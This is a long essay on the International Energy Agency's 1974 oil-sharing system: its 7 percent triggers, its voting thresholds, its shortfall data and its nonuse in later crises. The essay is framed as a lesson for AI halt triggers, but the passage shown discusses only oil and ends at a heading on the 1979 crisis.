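# The IEA's oil-sharing trigger: why it went unused and what that implies for AI halt triggers

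## The 1974 oil-sharing agreement

The International Energy Agency (IEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Paris. Sixteen industrial countries founded it in November 1974, after Arab oil producers cut their exports and the price of oil quadrupled. Today it has 32 members and is best known for its market reports and releases of emergency oil. Its founding treaty also created a more drastic measure, the oil-sharing system. If the members together lost 7 percent of their oil supplies, each would have to cut consumption, and members with more than their share of the remaining oil would have to pass some to members with less. International officials were to start the system by making a technical finding that the loss had occurred or was on its way, and governments did not have to vote first.

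Governments responded to several later oil crises by other means. The reasons are relevant to artificial intelligence because some proposals for governing it rely on a similar design. An AI halt trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that is supposed to stop specified AI training or deployment when it occurs.

### The crisis of 1973-74

In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Arab producers began to cut their output from about 20.8 million barrels per day (mb/d) to about 15.8 mb/d. They said they would cut further each month until they got what they wanted. They also embargoed several countries, chiefly the United States, along with the Netherlands, Denmark, Portugal, Rhodesia and South Africa. The reference price of a barrel rose from $2.59 to $11.65 by 1 January 1974. These figures come from the IEA's official history (1994) by Richard Scott, a former legal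 adviser to the agency.

The importing countries already had a common organisation, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), with 24 members. Its European members had a plan for sharing oil. Ships and aircraft would get all their fuel. Ninety percent of the remaining oil would be divided automatically among the countries in proportion to their normal consumption, and a committee would allocate the other 10 percent to countries in serious difficulty. But only the OECD Council could put the plan into effect, and it had to agree unanimously. One vote against would block the plan, though an abstention would not.

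Nobody officially proposed using the plan. A panel of fifteen oil companies was supposed to advise on it but never met during the crisis, because convening it required the same unanimous approval. Each government looked after its own interests. The companies divided what oil they had among their customers, often in proportion to past or forecast consumption, and took the political blame for it from both producers and consumers. In *Role of the IEA in World Energy Supplies*, a 1980 speech in Houston, Scott said that a scramble for oil distributes it unfairly, pushes up prices and creates political uncertainty among the importers.

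The IEA's official history puts most of the blame on the unanimity rule, but it also quotes a 1975 essay by Ulf Lantzke, the agency's first Executive Director, that gave a longer list of causes. Lantzke wrote that governments trusted the oil market to adjust and that some may have worried about offending the exporters, but he thought the decisive cause was a lack of information. Negotiators can write a new voting rule into a treaty and require companies to report better data, but they can do much less about a government that would rather not share its oil or is afraid of its suppliers.

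### From Washington to Paris

Henry Kissinger, the American Secretary of State, proposed a new body in a speech in London in December 1973. Ministers from thirteen countries met at the Washington Energy Conference on 11-13 February 1974, where the United States offered to share part of its own petroleum, including domestic production, in an emergency. In their joint statement, the ministers listed emergency allocation as only one of several subjects and set up a group to work out the details, but France did not agree to this.

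The other twelve countries negotiated in Brussels from March to November, and Austria, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and Turkey later joined them. They chose to place the new agency inside the OECD, where it could use existing staff and good statistics, but to give it its own voting rules. The OECD Council had to approve the agency unanimously, even though the agency was designed to avoid the Council's unanimity rule. Until shortly before the vote, it was unclear whether France would block the decision. On 15 November 1974 France, Finland and Greece abstained, and the decision passed. Three days later in Paris, the founding members signed the Agreement on an International Energy Program. Norway, which had taken part in the talks, made a separate agreement with the agency.

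Scott writes in the IEA's history that the founders had concluded that a secretariat should start oil sharing as part of a technical assessment, so that no prior unanimous decision would be necessary. He compiled his list of lessons two decades later, partly from what the treaty ended up containing, so it may make the founders' thinking look tidier than it was. In a 1980 speech, closer to the events, he likewise said that the agency could act through its secretariat in "a more or less automatic system without the need for political decisions", though how automatic it was depends on the treaty's detailed terms.

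### Reserves, restraint and allocation

Étienne Davignon, the Belgian diplomat who chaired most of the negotiations, described the arrangement as a sort of insurance policy based on equal sacrifice by every member. The agreement consists of three obligations.

The *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (2022), the treaty in its current text, requires members to hold emergency oil reserves. At first, each country had to keep enough to sustain its consumption for 60 days with no net oil imports. Members later raised the requirement in steps to 90 days, where it has stood since January 1980. Because the requirement is based on net imports, it grows with a country's dependence on foreign oil. Members may also meet it with spare production capacity or the ability to switch to other fuels, but up to 1994 they used stored oil alone. As a group they held more than required, with reserves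 equal to 109 days of net imports in July 1975 and 193 days in 1986, according to the second volume of the IEA's history. A few countries occasionally fell short.

Demand restraint is the obligation to reduce consumption in an emergency. Every member must have a programme ready at all times but may choose its own measures, such as speed limits, bans on weekend driving, lower temperatures in buildings and fuel rationing. Compliance is much harder to check than the size of a member's oil reserves, and Scott admits in the IEA's history that reviewers had to assess "sometimes obscure and vague measures". A member with reserves above its required level may use the surplus instead of cutting demand.

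Allocation is the redirection of oil from members with more than their entitlement to members with less. The entitlement is the member's supply right, and the treaty defines it by a formula:

Supply right = permitted consumption − required reserve draw

A member's permitted consumption is its normal consumption minus the compulsory cut. The group's shortfall is the gap between the permitted consumption of all members and the oil available to them. Each member's reserve draw is a share of that shortfall, proportional to its share of the group's total reserve commitments.

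In a hypothetical example, the members normally consume 40 mb/d and lose a tenth of their supply, leaving 36 mb/d. A 7 percent cut lowers permitted consumption to 37.2 mb/d, so 1.2 mb/d must come from reserves. A country that normally consumes 2 mb/d may now consume 1.86 mb/d. If it holds 5 percent of the group's reserve commitments, it must draw 0.06 mb/d from its reserves, which leaves a supply right of 1.8 mb/d. The other members owe it 0.2 mb/d if its own wells and the tankers still reaching it supply only 1.6 mb/d, but it owes them 0.1 mb/d if those sources supply 1.9 mb/d.

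The receiving country pays for the oil at the price of comparable commercial deals. The formula assumes that the country has cut its demand and has reserves to draw on, so a country that neglects these duties gets no extra oil and is left with a shortfall. The treaty lets a member cut demand further instead of drawing down its reserves.

### The two triggers

The general trigger applies when the members as a group lose, or can reasonably be expected to lose, oil supplies equal to at least 7 percent of their consumption over a recent four-quarter period. Each member must then cut its consumption by 7 percent, and allocation begins. If the loss reaches 12 percent, the required cut rises to 10 percent.

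The steps determine how much of the loss is met by cutting consumption and how much by drawing on reserves. At a loss of exactly 7 percent, restraint covers all of it and allocation only evens out the differences between countries. As the loss grows towards 12 percent, reserves have to cover the rest, up to almost 5 percent of normal consumption. At 12 percent, restraint rises to 10 percent and reserves cover the remaining 2 percent. Once the required draws reach half of members' reserve commitments, governments have to decide on further measures.

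The selective trigger covers an embargo that hits one country and spares its neighbours, as had happened to the Netherlands. It starts sharing for any member whose own loss exceeds 7 percent, even if the group as a whole is below the threshold. The affected country absorbs the first 7 percent itself, and the others make up the remainder in proportion to their consumption. A country that normally consumes 0.5 mb/d and loses 12 percent of it, or 0.06 mb/d, would absorb 0.035 mb/d and receive 0.025 mb/d. The other members can supply that oil from reserves or by saving, as they choose, and don't have to cut their own consumption by 7 percent. The rule also applies to a major region of a country if the region's oil market is poorly connected to the rest of the country.

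The selective trigger therefore places a much smaller burden on the group than the general trigger does. It is also the one smaller countries were more likely to need.

### The agency's organs and the oil companies

The Secretariat is the IEA's staff of international civil servants, led by the Executive Director. In 1980 it had about 125 members, who answered to the agency's organs rather than to their own governments. The Secretariat makes the finding, which is the formal determination that a qualifying loss has occurred or can reasonably be expected.

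The Governing Board sits above it and is made up of ministers or senior officials from every member government. The Board can overturn a finding, but only by a special majority. It can also decide on measures outside the sharing system. Each country has three basic votes, and most have further votes based on their oil consumption, so the United States now has 45 of 190 and Japan 17. In ordinary business the Board seldom relies on these weights and decides by consensus, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA organization reflects autonomy, member consensus*. A Management Committee of government officials checks the data behind a finding before the Board meets. In normal times, a standing group on emergencies reviews each country's reserves and restraint programmes.

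None of these bodies owns tankers, so oil companies would have had to move most of the oil. The companies also had much of the information that the OECD had lacked in 1973. The treaty therefore requires governments to collect data from the companies in their territory and pass it to the Secretariat, which must consult companies before it makes a finding. An industry advisory board must be in place by the time sharing starts. Under the agency's operating rules, companies would first redirect cargoes voluntarily, and governments would give orders only if that was not enough.

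### The record

The IEA appears never to have started the sharing system in a real disruption. According to the IEA's history, it had not done so by 1994, despite the crisis of 1979-81 and the Gulf crisis of 1990-91. Since then members have responded to Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the Libyan crisis in 2011, the energy crisis of 2022 and the 2026 closure of the Strait of Hormuz with coordinated stock releases. In a coordinated release, governments agree to sell or release emergency oil together in response to a particular disruption. AzerNEWS's *IEA nations agree to release 400 million barrels of oil* counts the March 2026 release as the sixth since 1974 and says the first came during the Gulf War. Al Bayan's *وكالة الطاقة الدولية*, on the IEA's monthly report in November 2026, gives a schedule of stock withdrawals up to February 2027 in response to the Hormuz closure and does not mention sharing.

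Disuse alone proves little about the rule, because the members may never have lost enough oil to trigger it. According to the figure Scott gave in 1980, the shortfall in early 1979 was about half of the required 7 percent. If the shortfalls in later crises were also below 7 percent, the conditions for the general trigger were never met and nobody disobeyed it.

That defence is weaker for the selective trigger. Some countries did have losses of 7 percent, according to the IEA's history, and Sweden formally asked the agency to act in 1979. Scott, the agency's own historian, writes that members found other solutions "despite the presence of the formal conditions necessary to activate the Sharing System". He considered the outcome acceptable, but he had no obvious reason to overstate the case that the conditions had been met.

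Supply statistics cannot show whether governments would have been willing to act. Even if the threshold had clearly been crossed, they would still have had to let the officials' finding stand, impose cuts on their own drivers and factories, and in some cases let oil go to another country. A lower threshold or faster data would help with a measurement problem but would not make an unwilling government share. The two problems are hard to distinguish in practice, because a government that does not want to share has an incentive to argue that the loss has not reached 7 percent.

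## How far the trigger was automatic

The founders wanted oil sharing to start without a prior vote, and Scott later called the result more or less automatic. People use that word for several different properties of a rule, and four questions help to separate them:

- Who establishes the facts?
- What happens if nobody acts after that?
- How many votes does it take to stop the process?
- How much judgement does the rule leave to the people who apply it?

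The IEA's trigger is more automatic than the OECD's oil plan of 1973, which could not start without a unanimous vote, but less automatic than an electrical fuse. A fuse is automatic on all four counts. Too much current melts a wire and cuts the power, and nobody has to take a reading, hold a vote or interpret anything.

### From the finding to the first cuts

Article 12 of the *Agreement on an International Energy Program* provides that demand restraint and allocation "shall be activated" when members lose enough oil. Under Article 19, the Secretariat "shall make a finding" once the conditions are met, and it must state the size of the loss for each country and for the group. In practice, the Executive Director alone makes the findings, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA marks 25th anniversary with expanded role* (1999).

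Governments hear about a finding before the Secretariat reports it, because the Secretariat must keep the Management Committee informed of its deliberations. The Secretariat must also consult oil companies on whether the measures are appropriate. The treaty sets no deadline for this stage, and its time limits start only when the Secretariat reports its finding.

Suppose it does so on 1 March. The Management Committee has 48 hours to meet and check the data, and another 48 hours to report to the Governing Board, so the report is due by 5 March. The Board must meet by 7 March and has until 9 March to decide against the measures. If it does not, the activation is confirmed, and every member must put the measures into effect within 15 days, by 24 March. In the second volume of the IEA's history, Scott gives the maximum as 24 days. The steps add up to 23 days, or 24 if 1 March counts as the first.

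The drafters expected ministers to sit on the Board and senior officials on the Committee, so that officials would check the data before ministers reviewed the finding. But at its first meeting, on the day the agency began work in November 1974, the Board decided to treat its meetings as joint meetings with the Committee, and by 1994 the Committee had never met by itself, according to the first volume of the IEA's history. The same people would therefore have checked the data and decided whether to let the finding stand.

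With the same large majority it needs to stop all the measures, the Board can instead activate only some of them or change the deadline. Scott presents the power over deadlines as a way to act faster, though the wording would also allow a delay. Under Article 22, the Board can also adopt emergency measures that the treaty does not provide for, at any time, by unanimous vote. Scott reads this as allowing it to act on the first day of a crisis.

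Opponents of sharing may have to win several votes to block it. If the group's loss is above 12 percent, the Board must decide separately on the stricter measures for a 12 percent loss, the milder measures for a 7 percent loss, and help for each country that qualifies on its own. If the Board stops a measure, an ordinary majority can restore it at any time.

The measures end by a similar procedure. When the loss falls below the threshold, or the Secretariat can reasonably expect it to, the Secretariat makes a new finding. The Committee and the Board have nine days in all to review it, and the measures lapse unless a special majority votes to keep them. According to Scott, the Secretariat would repeat its calculation every month while sharing was in force. Governments that wanted to stop before such a finding would need a special majority under Article 24.

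If a crisis lasts until the required draws reach half of members' reserve commitments, the Secretariat makes another finding, but stricter measures then take effect only if the Board approves them by special majority. A minority too small to prevent sharing from starting could therefore block stricter measures when reserves were running low.

Confirmation also creates only a legal duty. The drafters provided no formal sanctions, and Scott notes that words such as "enforcement" and "penalty" do not appear in the text. He thought that members would comply because they valued the protection, and that a serious failure by one would weaken the others' resolve.

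### The votes needed to stop a finding

The special majority needed to overturn a finding differs between the two triggers. For the general trigger, Scott put it at about 75 percent of the countries, holding at least 60 percent of the voting power. The current treaty is consistent with this. It requires 114 of the 190 combined votes, which include votes based on oil consumption, and 68 of the 90 basic votes. Each country has three basic votes, so at least 23 of the 30 countries must agree. In 1994 the requirement was 17 of the 22 countries with votes, which is also about 77 percent.

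The list of 30 countries dates from February 2022 and omits Norway, which has a separate agreement. The IEA has since invited Latvia to become its 32nd member (IEA, 2024) and Colombia to become its 33rd (IEA, 2026). When a country joins, the Board must agree unanimously on any changes to the votes and thresholds. Those changes must follow the same principles, so the proportion is unlikely to change much.

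Any eight of the 30 countries can uphold a finding by not voting against it. Fewer can do so if they hold enough consumption votes. For example, the United States, Japan, Germany and France together hold 81 of the combined votes. The other countries hold 109, five too few to overturn a finding. The United States alone can neither uphold nor stop a finding. According to the IEA's history, the founders intended that neither the United States nor the European Community countries as a group could stop the general trigger without substantial support from others.

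Stopping the selective trigger is harder still. At least 27 of the 30 countries have to vote against helping the affected member, regardless of how much oil they consume. Scott explains that other countries have less reason to make sacrifices when only one or a few are short of oil. The rule originally required all but two members to vote against sharing, and the Board changed this to all but three when Portugal joined in 1980.

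An embargoed country therefore needs only three others not to vote against it, because 26 votes against would not be enough to stop the sharing. Those three need not attend, since the special majorities are fixed numbers and an absence does not count as a vote against.

### Why civil servants decide first

Scott gives a reason, beyond the unanimity rule, why the founders let governments intervene only after the finding that an emergency existed. If governments had to make that finding, even as a group, politics could influence it just when the system most needed to be free of politics.

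Under this order, a reluctant government has to act to prevent sharing. In 1973 it could avoid sharing by keeping quiet. After an IEA finding, sharing goes ahead unless an opponent argues against it and persuades at least 22 other governments to join in within eight days of the Secretariat's report. The Board meets in private and keeps no minutes of its meetings of officials, so opponents would at least not have to argue in public.

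Scott describes the Secretariat as politically neutral, and it may well be neutral between members. But it is not independent of the members as a group, because the Governing Board appoints the Executive Director. An Executive Director who expected the Board to overturn or resent a finding would have a reason to wait for better data. The voting record cannot show whether this ever happened. According to the IEA's history, the Secretariat had made no findings by 1994, so the Board had never had to vote on one.

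### The Lantzke letter of 1980

The treaty defines the triggers only by the size of the loss. But according to Scott, the founders had meant only some kinds of loss to count, and the Governing Board asked Ulf Lantzke, then Executive Director, to report on the matter. He replied in a letter to the heads of the national delegations on 2 June 1980, the year after Sweden asked for sharing.

Lantzke concluded that the system was intended for cases in which producing countries cut their exports for economic or political reasons. It also covered interruptions of production or transport by war, other hostile acts or major natural disasters. He excluded four kinds of loss:

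- fluctuations in supply due to normal market forces
- the oil industry's ordinary operational difficulties
- strikes
- shortages for which sharing would soon become unnecessary, because enough oil was likely to start flowing again.

The Board incorporated the letter into the agency's Emergency Management Manual, so the Secretariat has to follow it when deciding whether to make a finding. The exclusions do not appear in the treaty, although Article 19 requires the Secretariat to report the nature of a loss as well as its amount.

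The exclusions are sensible because sharing could take more than three weeks to begin, and there would be little point in rationing petrol across the member countries over a strike that was about to end. The letter also confirmed that embargoes and wars, the events the founders had most reason to fear, do count.

But to apply the exclusions, the Secretariat has to judge why oil is missing or how long it will be missing, neither of which it can simply calculate. If oil workers strike to bring down their government, the loss comes from both a strike and a political conflict. If a war drives up prices and a country loses cargoes to buyers who pay more, one official could blame the war and another the market. Early in many crises, someone can plausibly predict that supplies will soon recover, and Lantzke set no number of days for "shortly" in the conclusion that Scott quotes. An Executive Director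 who would rather wait can therefore often find a defensible reason in the letter.

Scott concedes that the system is "not a fully self-executing one". Even the 7 percent figure depends partly on estimates, and he writes that the judgements required by the letter "reduce somewhat the automaticity" of the trigger. "Somewhat" seems fair for a plain embargo, where there would be little to argue about except the length of the disruption, but it understates how much those judgements reduce automaticity when losses reach a country through the market.

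The letter left the decision with the Secretariat and did not affect the voting rules. The treaty's wording alone obliged officials to make a finding once they accepted that a country had lost more than 7 percent, but the letter gave them grounds to decline even then.

### When the loss is large enough and no finding follows

Suppose a country has lost 9 percent of its oil and nobody disputes the figure, but the Executive Director expects supplies to recover and makes no finding. Under Article 21, the country can request one, as Sweden did in 1979, and the Secretariat has 72 hours to respond. If the Secretariat still makes no finding, the country can have the Management Committee meet within 48 hours and report to the Governing Board within another 48. The Board must meet within 48 hours of receiving the report. One member can therefore bring its case before all the others within nine days,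 even if the Secretariat thinks the case is weak.

However, the country cannot use Article 21 to compel the Secretariat to make a finding, and at the Board, sharing begins only if a majority finds that the conditions are fulfilled. Scott writes that a strong majority of the Board could reverse the Secretariat's decision to activate the system or not to activate it. But to reverse a decision not to activate, the treaty requires only an ordinary majority (60 percent of the combined votes and half of the basic votes cast).

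The table compares the two routes for the 30 countries on the 2022 list, assuming that all of them vote.

| | With a finding (Article 19) | Without a finding (Article 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Who establishes the loss | The Secretariat | The Governing Board |
| If the Board does not decide | Sharing begins | Sharing does not begin |
| Time for the Board to decide once it meets | 48 hours | No limit |
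| General trigger | 23 countries with 114 combined votes can stop sharing | 15 countries with 114 combined votes can start sharing |
| Selective trigger | 27 countries can stop sharing | 15 countries with 114 combined votes can start sharing |

With a finding, the country that has lost 9 percent needs three others to refrain from voting against it. Without a finding, it needs at least 14 others to vote for it, including enough large consumers to reach 114 votes. A finding has a similar effect under the general trigger. The United States, Japan, Germany and France can together prevent the other 26 countries from stopping sharing if there is a finding, and from starting it if there is not.

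The difference is greater because the Board prefers to decide by consensus, meaning that no member objects strongly enough to insist on a vote. It does occasionally vote, as in 1976, when it adopted a paragraph of the Emergency Management Manual over Italy's opposition. But according to the IEA's history, when a minority was large enough to prevent a decision and further talks failed, the Board deferred or dropped the matter. Such a deadlock would let sharing go ahead after a finding, but would leave a country that had made a request under Article 21 without help.

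Article 21 is still less restrictive than the OECD's rule, because no country has a veto. Even the United States would need at least three allies to prevent sharing. But it again leaves the decision to governments, and the founders had not wanted the process to start with them. The coordinated stock releases that members later preferred also depend on a decision by governments.

The drafters could have closed the gap by treating an unanswered request as a finding. Any country could then have started the process alone, however weak its case, and under the present numbers 27 governments would have had to vote against sharing to stop it. Countries with oil to spare would have had little reason to sign such a treaty.

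## What counts as a 7 percent shortfall

The Secretariat needs a number before it can make a finding. For the group as a whole, it compares two quantities:

Shortfall (%) = (normal supplies − disrupted supplies) ÷ normal supplies × 100

Normal supplies are the members' average daily consumption over the most recent four-quarter period. Disrupted supplies are the oil they receive, or can expect to receive, during the crisis. For the selective trigger, the Secretariat makes the same calculation with one country's figures.

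### Recorded and estimated figures

Governments report oil statistics to the IEA every month, and the Secretariat uses them to determine normal supplies. In the second volume of the IEA's history, Scott calls this step mechanical, although the agency can adjust the reference period.

Disrupted supplies are harder to establish, because much of the oil in question has not arrived yet. The best source is a pair of emergency forms, Questionnaires A and B. Oil companies that cooperate with the agency fill in Questionnaire A. Each government fills in Questionnaire B, which also covers the companies that don't report to the agency directly. The forms cover:

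- production of crude oil and natural gas liquids (light fuels that come out of the ground with natural gas)
- imports and exports of crude oil and refined products
- stocks and changes in stocks, including oil at sea, oil held abroad and oil held for other countries.

Each form covers the current month, the two before it and the two after it, so even a complete set of forms contains forecasts. For the coming months, companies and governments give a realistic assessment of their scheduled cargoes, some of which may never sail.

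Filling in the forms is a lot of work, so the agency doesn't collect them routinely. The Executive Director has to request them, after consulting the chairman of the standing group on emergencies and contacting governments. The Executive Director did this in the 1979-81 crisis and again in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. In 1994 the Governing Board also allowed a shorter version of the forms. At that time about forty companies, with an estimated 70 percent of the international oil supply, were cooperating with the agency.

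Until the forms come in, the Secretariat uses a fallback method from the Emergency Management Manual. It starts with the latest quarterly forecast of the oil members would have received without the crisis. It then uses reports from governments, diplomats and the oil industry to estimate the net worldwide loss of oil. If the world has lost 6 percent of its supply, the Secretariat assumes members have lost 6 percent of theirs.

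The likely reason for this assumption is that nobody knows in the first days of a crisis where each cargo will end up. Companies can redirect tankers at sea, and in 1973 they often spread the shortage among their customers in proportion to consumption. The assumption also fits Article 11 of the treaty, under which members do not aim to increase their normal share of the world's oil during an emergency.

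But if all members lose the same percentage, none of them can be above 7 percent while the group is below it. The fallback method is therefore useless for the selective trigger, and the Secretariat has to use the affected country's own Questionnaire B instead. This means the main evidence of a country's need comes from the government requesting help, although officials can compare its figures with those of the companies.

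Officials in Washington disagreed about how good the data would be in a real emergency. *Unresolved Issues Remain Concerning U.S. Participation in the International Energy Agency* (1981), by Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), lists errors in the data among several problems that raised serious doubts about whether sharing would work. The Departments of Energy and Justice replied that a 1980 test had clearly shown that the system worked, but the auditors were not persuaded. A later GAO review, *Status Of U.S. Participation In The International Energy Agency's Emergency Sharing System*, is somewhat more positive. It finds that the IEA had made progress on a number of the problems, but that others remained or had arisen since.

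### A worked example

Suppose the members normally use 40 mb/d, so their 7 percent threshold is 2.8 mb/d. Before the crisis, forecasters expected the world to produce 80 mb/d and the members to receive 40 mb/d of that. A war then stops 7 mb/d of exports.

Those 7 mb/d are the gross loss, meaning all the oil that stops flowing from the affected producers. The Secretariat uses the net loss, which is what remains after other producers raise their output, so whether a war causes a 7 percent shortfall can depend on how much more they produce.

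| Extra output elsewhere | Net world loss | Members' shortfall | Share of normal supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 mb/d | 3.5 mb/d | 8.75% |
| 1.4 mb/d | 5.6 mb/d | 2.8 mb/d | 7% |
| 2 mb/d | 5 mb/d | 2.5 mb/d | 6.25% |

Published figures for past crises are often gross losses, which can mislead readers about how close members came to the threshold. An IEA pamphlet on its emergency system (2012) puts the gross peak loss during the Iranian revolution at 5.6 million barrels per day, the largest of the eleven disruptions it lists, but the shortfall in early 1979 was only about half of what the general trigger required.

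To estimate the net loss, officials have to judge how much extra oil other producers will deliver. According to the same pamphlet, the agency asks producing governments about this when it considers a joint response. They may promise more than they can pump. Spare capacity also doesn't help if the oil can't reach buyers, as may happen when a war closes a shipping route.

Timing adds to the uncertainty. Suppose the exports stop on 1 March and other producers promise an extra 2 mb/d. Tankers that loaded in February keep arriving for weeks, so the members still receive 39.5 mb/d in March, a shortfall of only 1.25 percent. The Secretariat can act on the larger loss expected in April, but its forecast depends on how much of the promised oil it expects to arrive. If it expects all of it, the shortfall is 6.25 percent. If it expects only 1.3 mb/d, the shortfall is just over 7.1 percent and it should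 make a finding.

Now suppose the estimate of 6.25 percent could be wrong by one percentage point either way, which for this group is 0.4 mb/d. The true shortfall could be anything from 5.25 to 7.25 percent, so the Secretariat can't tell whether the members have crossed the 7 percent threshold. With the same margin of error, any estimate between 6 and 8 percent would leave the question open.

This matters more because the obligations don't grow gradually with the loss. Under the general trigger, a group that has lost 6.9 percent has no duty to cut consumption, but at 7 percent its members must together cut it by 2.8 mb/d.

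The four-quarter base can also distort the result. If demand has been growing, members might have received 41 mb/d without the crisis. A 7 percent loss then leaves them with about 38.1 mb/d, only 4.7 percent below the 40 mb/d they consumed in the base period. In a recession the error goes the other way. If members would have received 39 mb/d, a loss of just 5 percent leaves about 37 mb/d and a shortfall of 7.4 percent, part of which is due to weak demand. The Secretariat could probably correct for this, since Lantzke's letter excludes normal market fluctuations, but it would again be relying on its own judgement.

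### Where the figure came from

At the Washington conference in February 1974, the United States proposed criteria for deciding when a shortage existed. *Oil Imports, Stock Withdrawals, and the IEP* (1974), a study by the US Central Intelligence Agency, describes the draft that negotiators had by July. If no member had lost more than 5 percent of its normal consumption, each would manage by itself. If at least one member had lost more than 5 percent but the group as a whole had lost no more than 7 percent, the crisis was "mild". Members that had lost more than 5 percent would then have to cut their consumption by 5 percent, and the group would share the remaining loss.

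The CIA wrote the amount left to share, in a case where two countries were above the line, as:

S = (C − 0.05(c₁ + c₂)) − P − I

C is the group's normal consumption, c₁ and c₂ are the normal consumption of the two countries, P is the group's production and I is its imports during the crisis. Suppose the group normally uses 40 mb/d, including 6 in the two countries, and still produces 15 and imports 23, so it is 2 mb/d short. The two countries save 0.3 mb/d, which leaves a shortfall of 1.7 mb/d for everyone to share. The negotiators had not yet settled how to divide this shortfall, and the analysts warned that using the rules for more severe crises would produce anomalous results. They suggested that each member first absorb its own loss up to 5 percent of its consumption.

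By September the draft set both triggers at 7 percent. In *Memorandum From the Chairman of the International Energy Review Group Working Group*, Thomas Enders, a State Department official, told Kissinger and other senior American officials that the draft was fully acceptable because it gave the United States a fairly low selective trigger. He expected other countries to reopen the question. If they did, he was willing to settle for 5 percent for the selective trigger and either 5 or 7 percent for the general one.

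He calculated how much of an embargo the United States would have to bear by itself. At 5 percent, he put this at about 850,000 barrels per day, which implies consumption of about 17 million barrels per day. At 7 percent, it would have been about 1.2 million barrels per day. Countries that expected to be the target of an embargo had reason to want a lower percentage than countries that expected to be helping others.

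Time's *A promising development on the energy front*, a report on the negotiators' agreement in principle, described the threshold as "still-to-be determined". The published record of the talks appears to contain no economic or technical calculation behind the choice of 7 percent. In both the July draft and the final treaty, a country's required cut matched the loss it had to absorb before it got help, so the negotiators may have been asking how much a country could save without outside oil. That would explain why the cut and the loss matched, but not why they chose 7 rather than 5.

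A threshold set by bargaining, like many speed limits, can still be useful. But without a stated reason for the figure, later officials could not test whether it still suited the oil market. Members raised the reserve requirement within a few years, but the general trigger is still 7 percent.

### Severe damage below the threshold

Critics of the trigger have had a more basic complaint, which is that it measures the wrong thing. A clear version appears in Oil & Gas Journal's *Iea's Weakening System* (1997), an editorial published when Germany and the United States were planning to sell some of their emergency crude to raise money. The argument goes like this:

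1. A buyer who loses one supplier competes for oil from others, so a shortage does not stay in one country as long as the market is working.
2. A large loss therefore raises the price everywhere, including in countries whose own suppliers are unaffected.
3. The higher price makes people use less oil and brings extra oil onto the market, which replaces some of what was lost.
4. Most of the damage then shows up in the price, and the missing barrels may be measurable only at the ports they should have left from.
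5. A disruption can therefore be very costly without leaving any importing country close to 7 percent short.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose that in the short run the price has to rise by 20 percent to cut oil use by 1 percent. A net loss of 3 percent would then push the price up by about 60 percent, say from $50 to $80 a barrel. Members that used 40 mb/d at a cost of $2 billion a day would use 38.8 mb/d and pay $3.1 billion. Their oil bill would rise by more than half while the shortfall was still 4 percentage points below the 7 percent threshold.

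Critics had in mind the Iranian crisis of 1979, when, according to GAO, oil prices rose 160 percent without a 7 percent shortage. Economists soon called such events sub-trigger crises. *The sub-trigger crisis* (Hubbard and Weiner, 1983) analysed flexible policies for using oil stocks, which governments could apply without waiting for the threshold. In 2012 the IEA accepted much of the critics' point, writing that even a fairly small disruption could significantly affect the market if production and refining were already stretched.

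The first premise overstates what has happened. Some members lost more than 7 percent in 1979, so the market had not spread the shortage evenly. The market can also hide only so much of a loss, because the Secretariat compares supplies with past consumption, regardless of whether people could still buy oil at the new price. If the price rises so much that members consume and import 10 percent less, they have a 10 percent shortfall, even if there are no queues at petrol stations.

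Rich countries may, however, be able to pass part of a loss on to poorer ones. If the same world of 80 mb/d lost a net 8 percent, or 6.4 mb/d, the members might outbid other buyers and lose only 2.6 mb/d, or 6.5 percent, while the rest of the world lost 3.8 mb/d, or 9.5 percent. Under the fallback method, the Secretariat would assume that the members had lost 8 percent and make a finding. With good data from the questionnaires, it would see that their loss was still below the 7 percent threshold.

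The objection is therefore convincing for small and medium disruptions, which are more common than very large ones. The Oil & Gas Journal went further and argued that, if the agency stuck rigidly to its trigger, it might never start sharing in any plausible emergency. The argument about prices isn't enough to support that claim, which also requires a judgement that the world will not lose much more oil than other producers can replace.

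### The case against a price trigger

The editorial recommended that the agency drop sharing and release stored oil in response to "valid market signals". In its 2012 pamphlet, the IEA rejects prices as a trigger for a joint response because they can rise without a supply disruption, and the response is meant to make up for a physical shortage.

Oil prices also rise when the world economy is booming, or when traders buy oil because they expect it to cost more next month. If a 50 percent price rise automatically started the sharing system, governments might have to ration petrol during a boom in which no producer had cut its exports. Releasing emergency reserves would not solve that problem, because the reserves would run down while demand stayed high.

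The reply is weaker when a real but modest loss sets off panic buying. Companies that fear a shortage fill their tanks, which takes more oil off the market and can raise the price much more than the original loss would justify. The editorial names discouraging this hoarding as one of the main uses of stored oil, since buyers have less reason to hoard if they believe governments will release it. An agency that waits for a large physical shortage may miss the period when a release would do the most good.

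A rule could require both an identifiable loss of supply and a sharp rise in price. An ordinary boom would then not trigger it, but someone would still have to decide how much of the price rise the loss caused, which is at least as debatable as the size of the loss.

Sharing is also harder to trigger by price because a price does not show which country should send oil to which. Even if everyone pays roughly the same price, officials still need each country's production, imports and normal consumption to work out its supply right. A price signal is better suited to stock releases, because the released oil adds to the whole market's supply. The IEA refuses to let price trigger even these, though it assesses a disruption's effect on the market before advising governments. Officials can therefore consider a price rise without a rule requiring them to act on it.

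## The 1979-1981 crisis and Sweden's request

In 1978 the world outside the communist bloc used about 52 mb/d of oil, according to the IEA's history. The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) produced about 38 mb/d, and Iran was one of its three main exporters. Iran's oil exports virtually stopped in December after months of political and labour unrest.

The IEA's Executive Director called for the emergency questionnaires. A few governments acted largely on their own. They let stocks fall below the agency's 90-day level, stopped buying for strategic reserves, or urged buyers not to pay the rising prices on the spot market, where traders sell single cargoes for prompt delivery.

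In a telegram to its embassies in late February 1979, the US State Department put the gross loss at 5 mb/d. Other producers had raised their output, which reduced the net loss to about 2 mb/d. Government experts at the IEA had just accepted the same net figure as an average for 1979. Brookings' *What Iran's 1979 revolution meant for US and global oil markets* gives a similar gross loss of 4.8 mb/d, or about 7 percent of world production, but a higher net loss of 4 to 5 percent, which would be about 3 mb/d.

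The lower estimate fits Scott's figure of about half the general trigger's 7 percent. In the same 1980 speech, he said IEA members accounted for about 75 percent of oil consumption in the "free world". If they bore that share of a 2 mb/d loss, they were missing 1.5 mb/d out of roughly 40 mb/d, or 3.75 percent.

### The March agreement to cut demand

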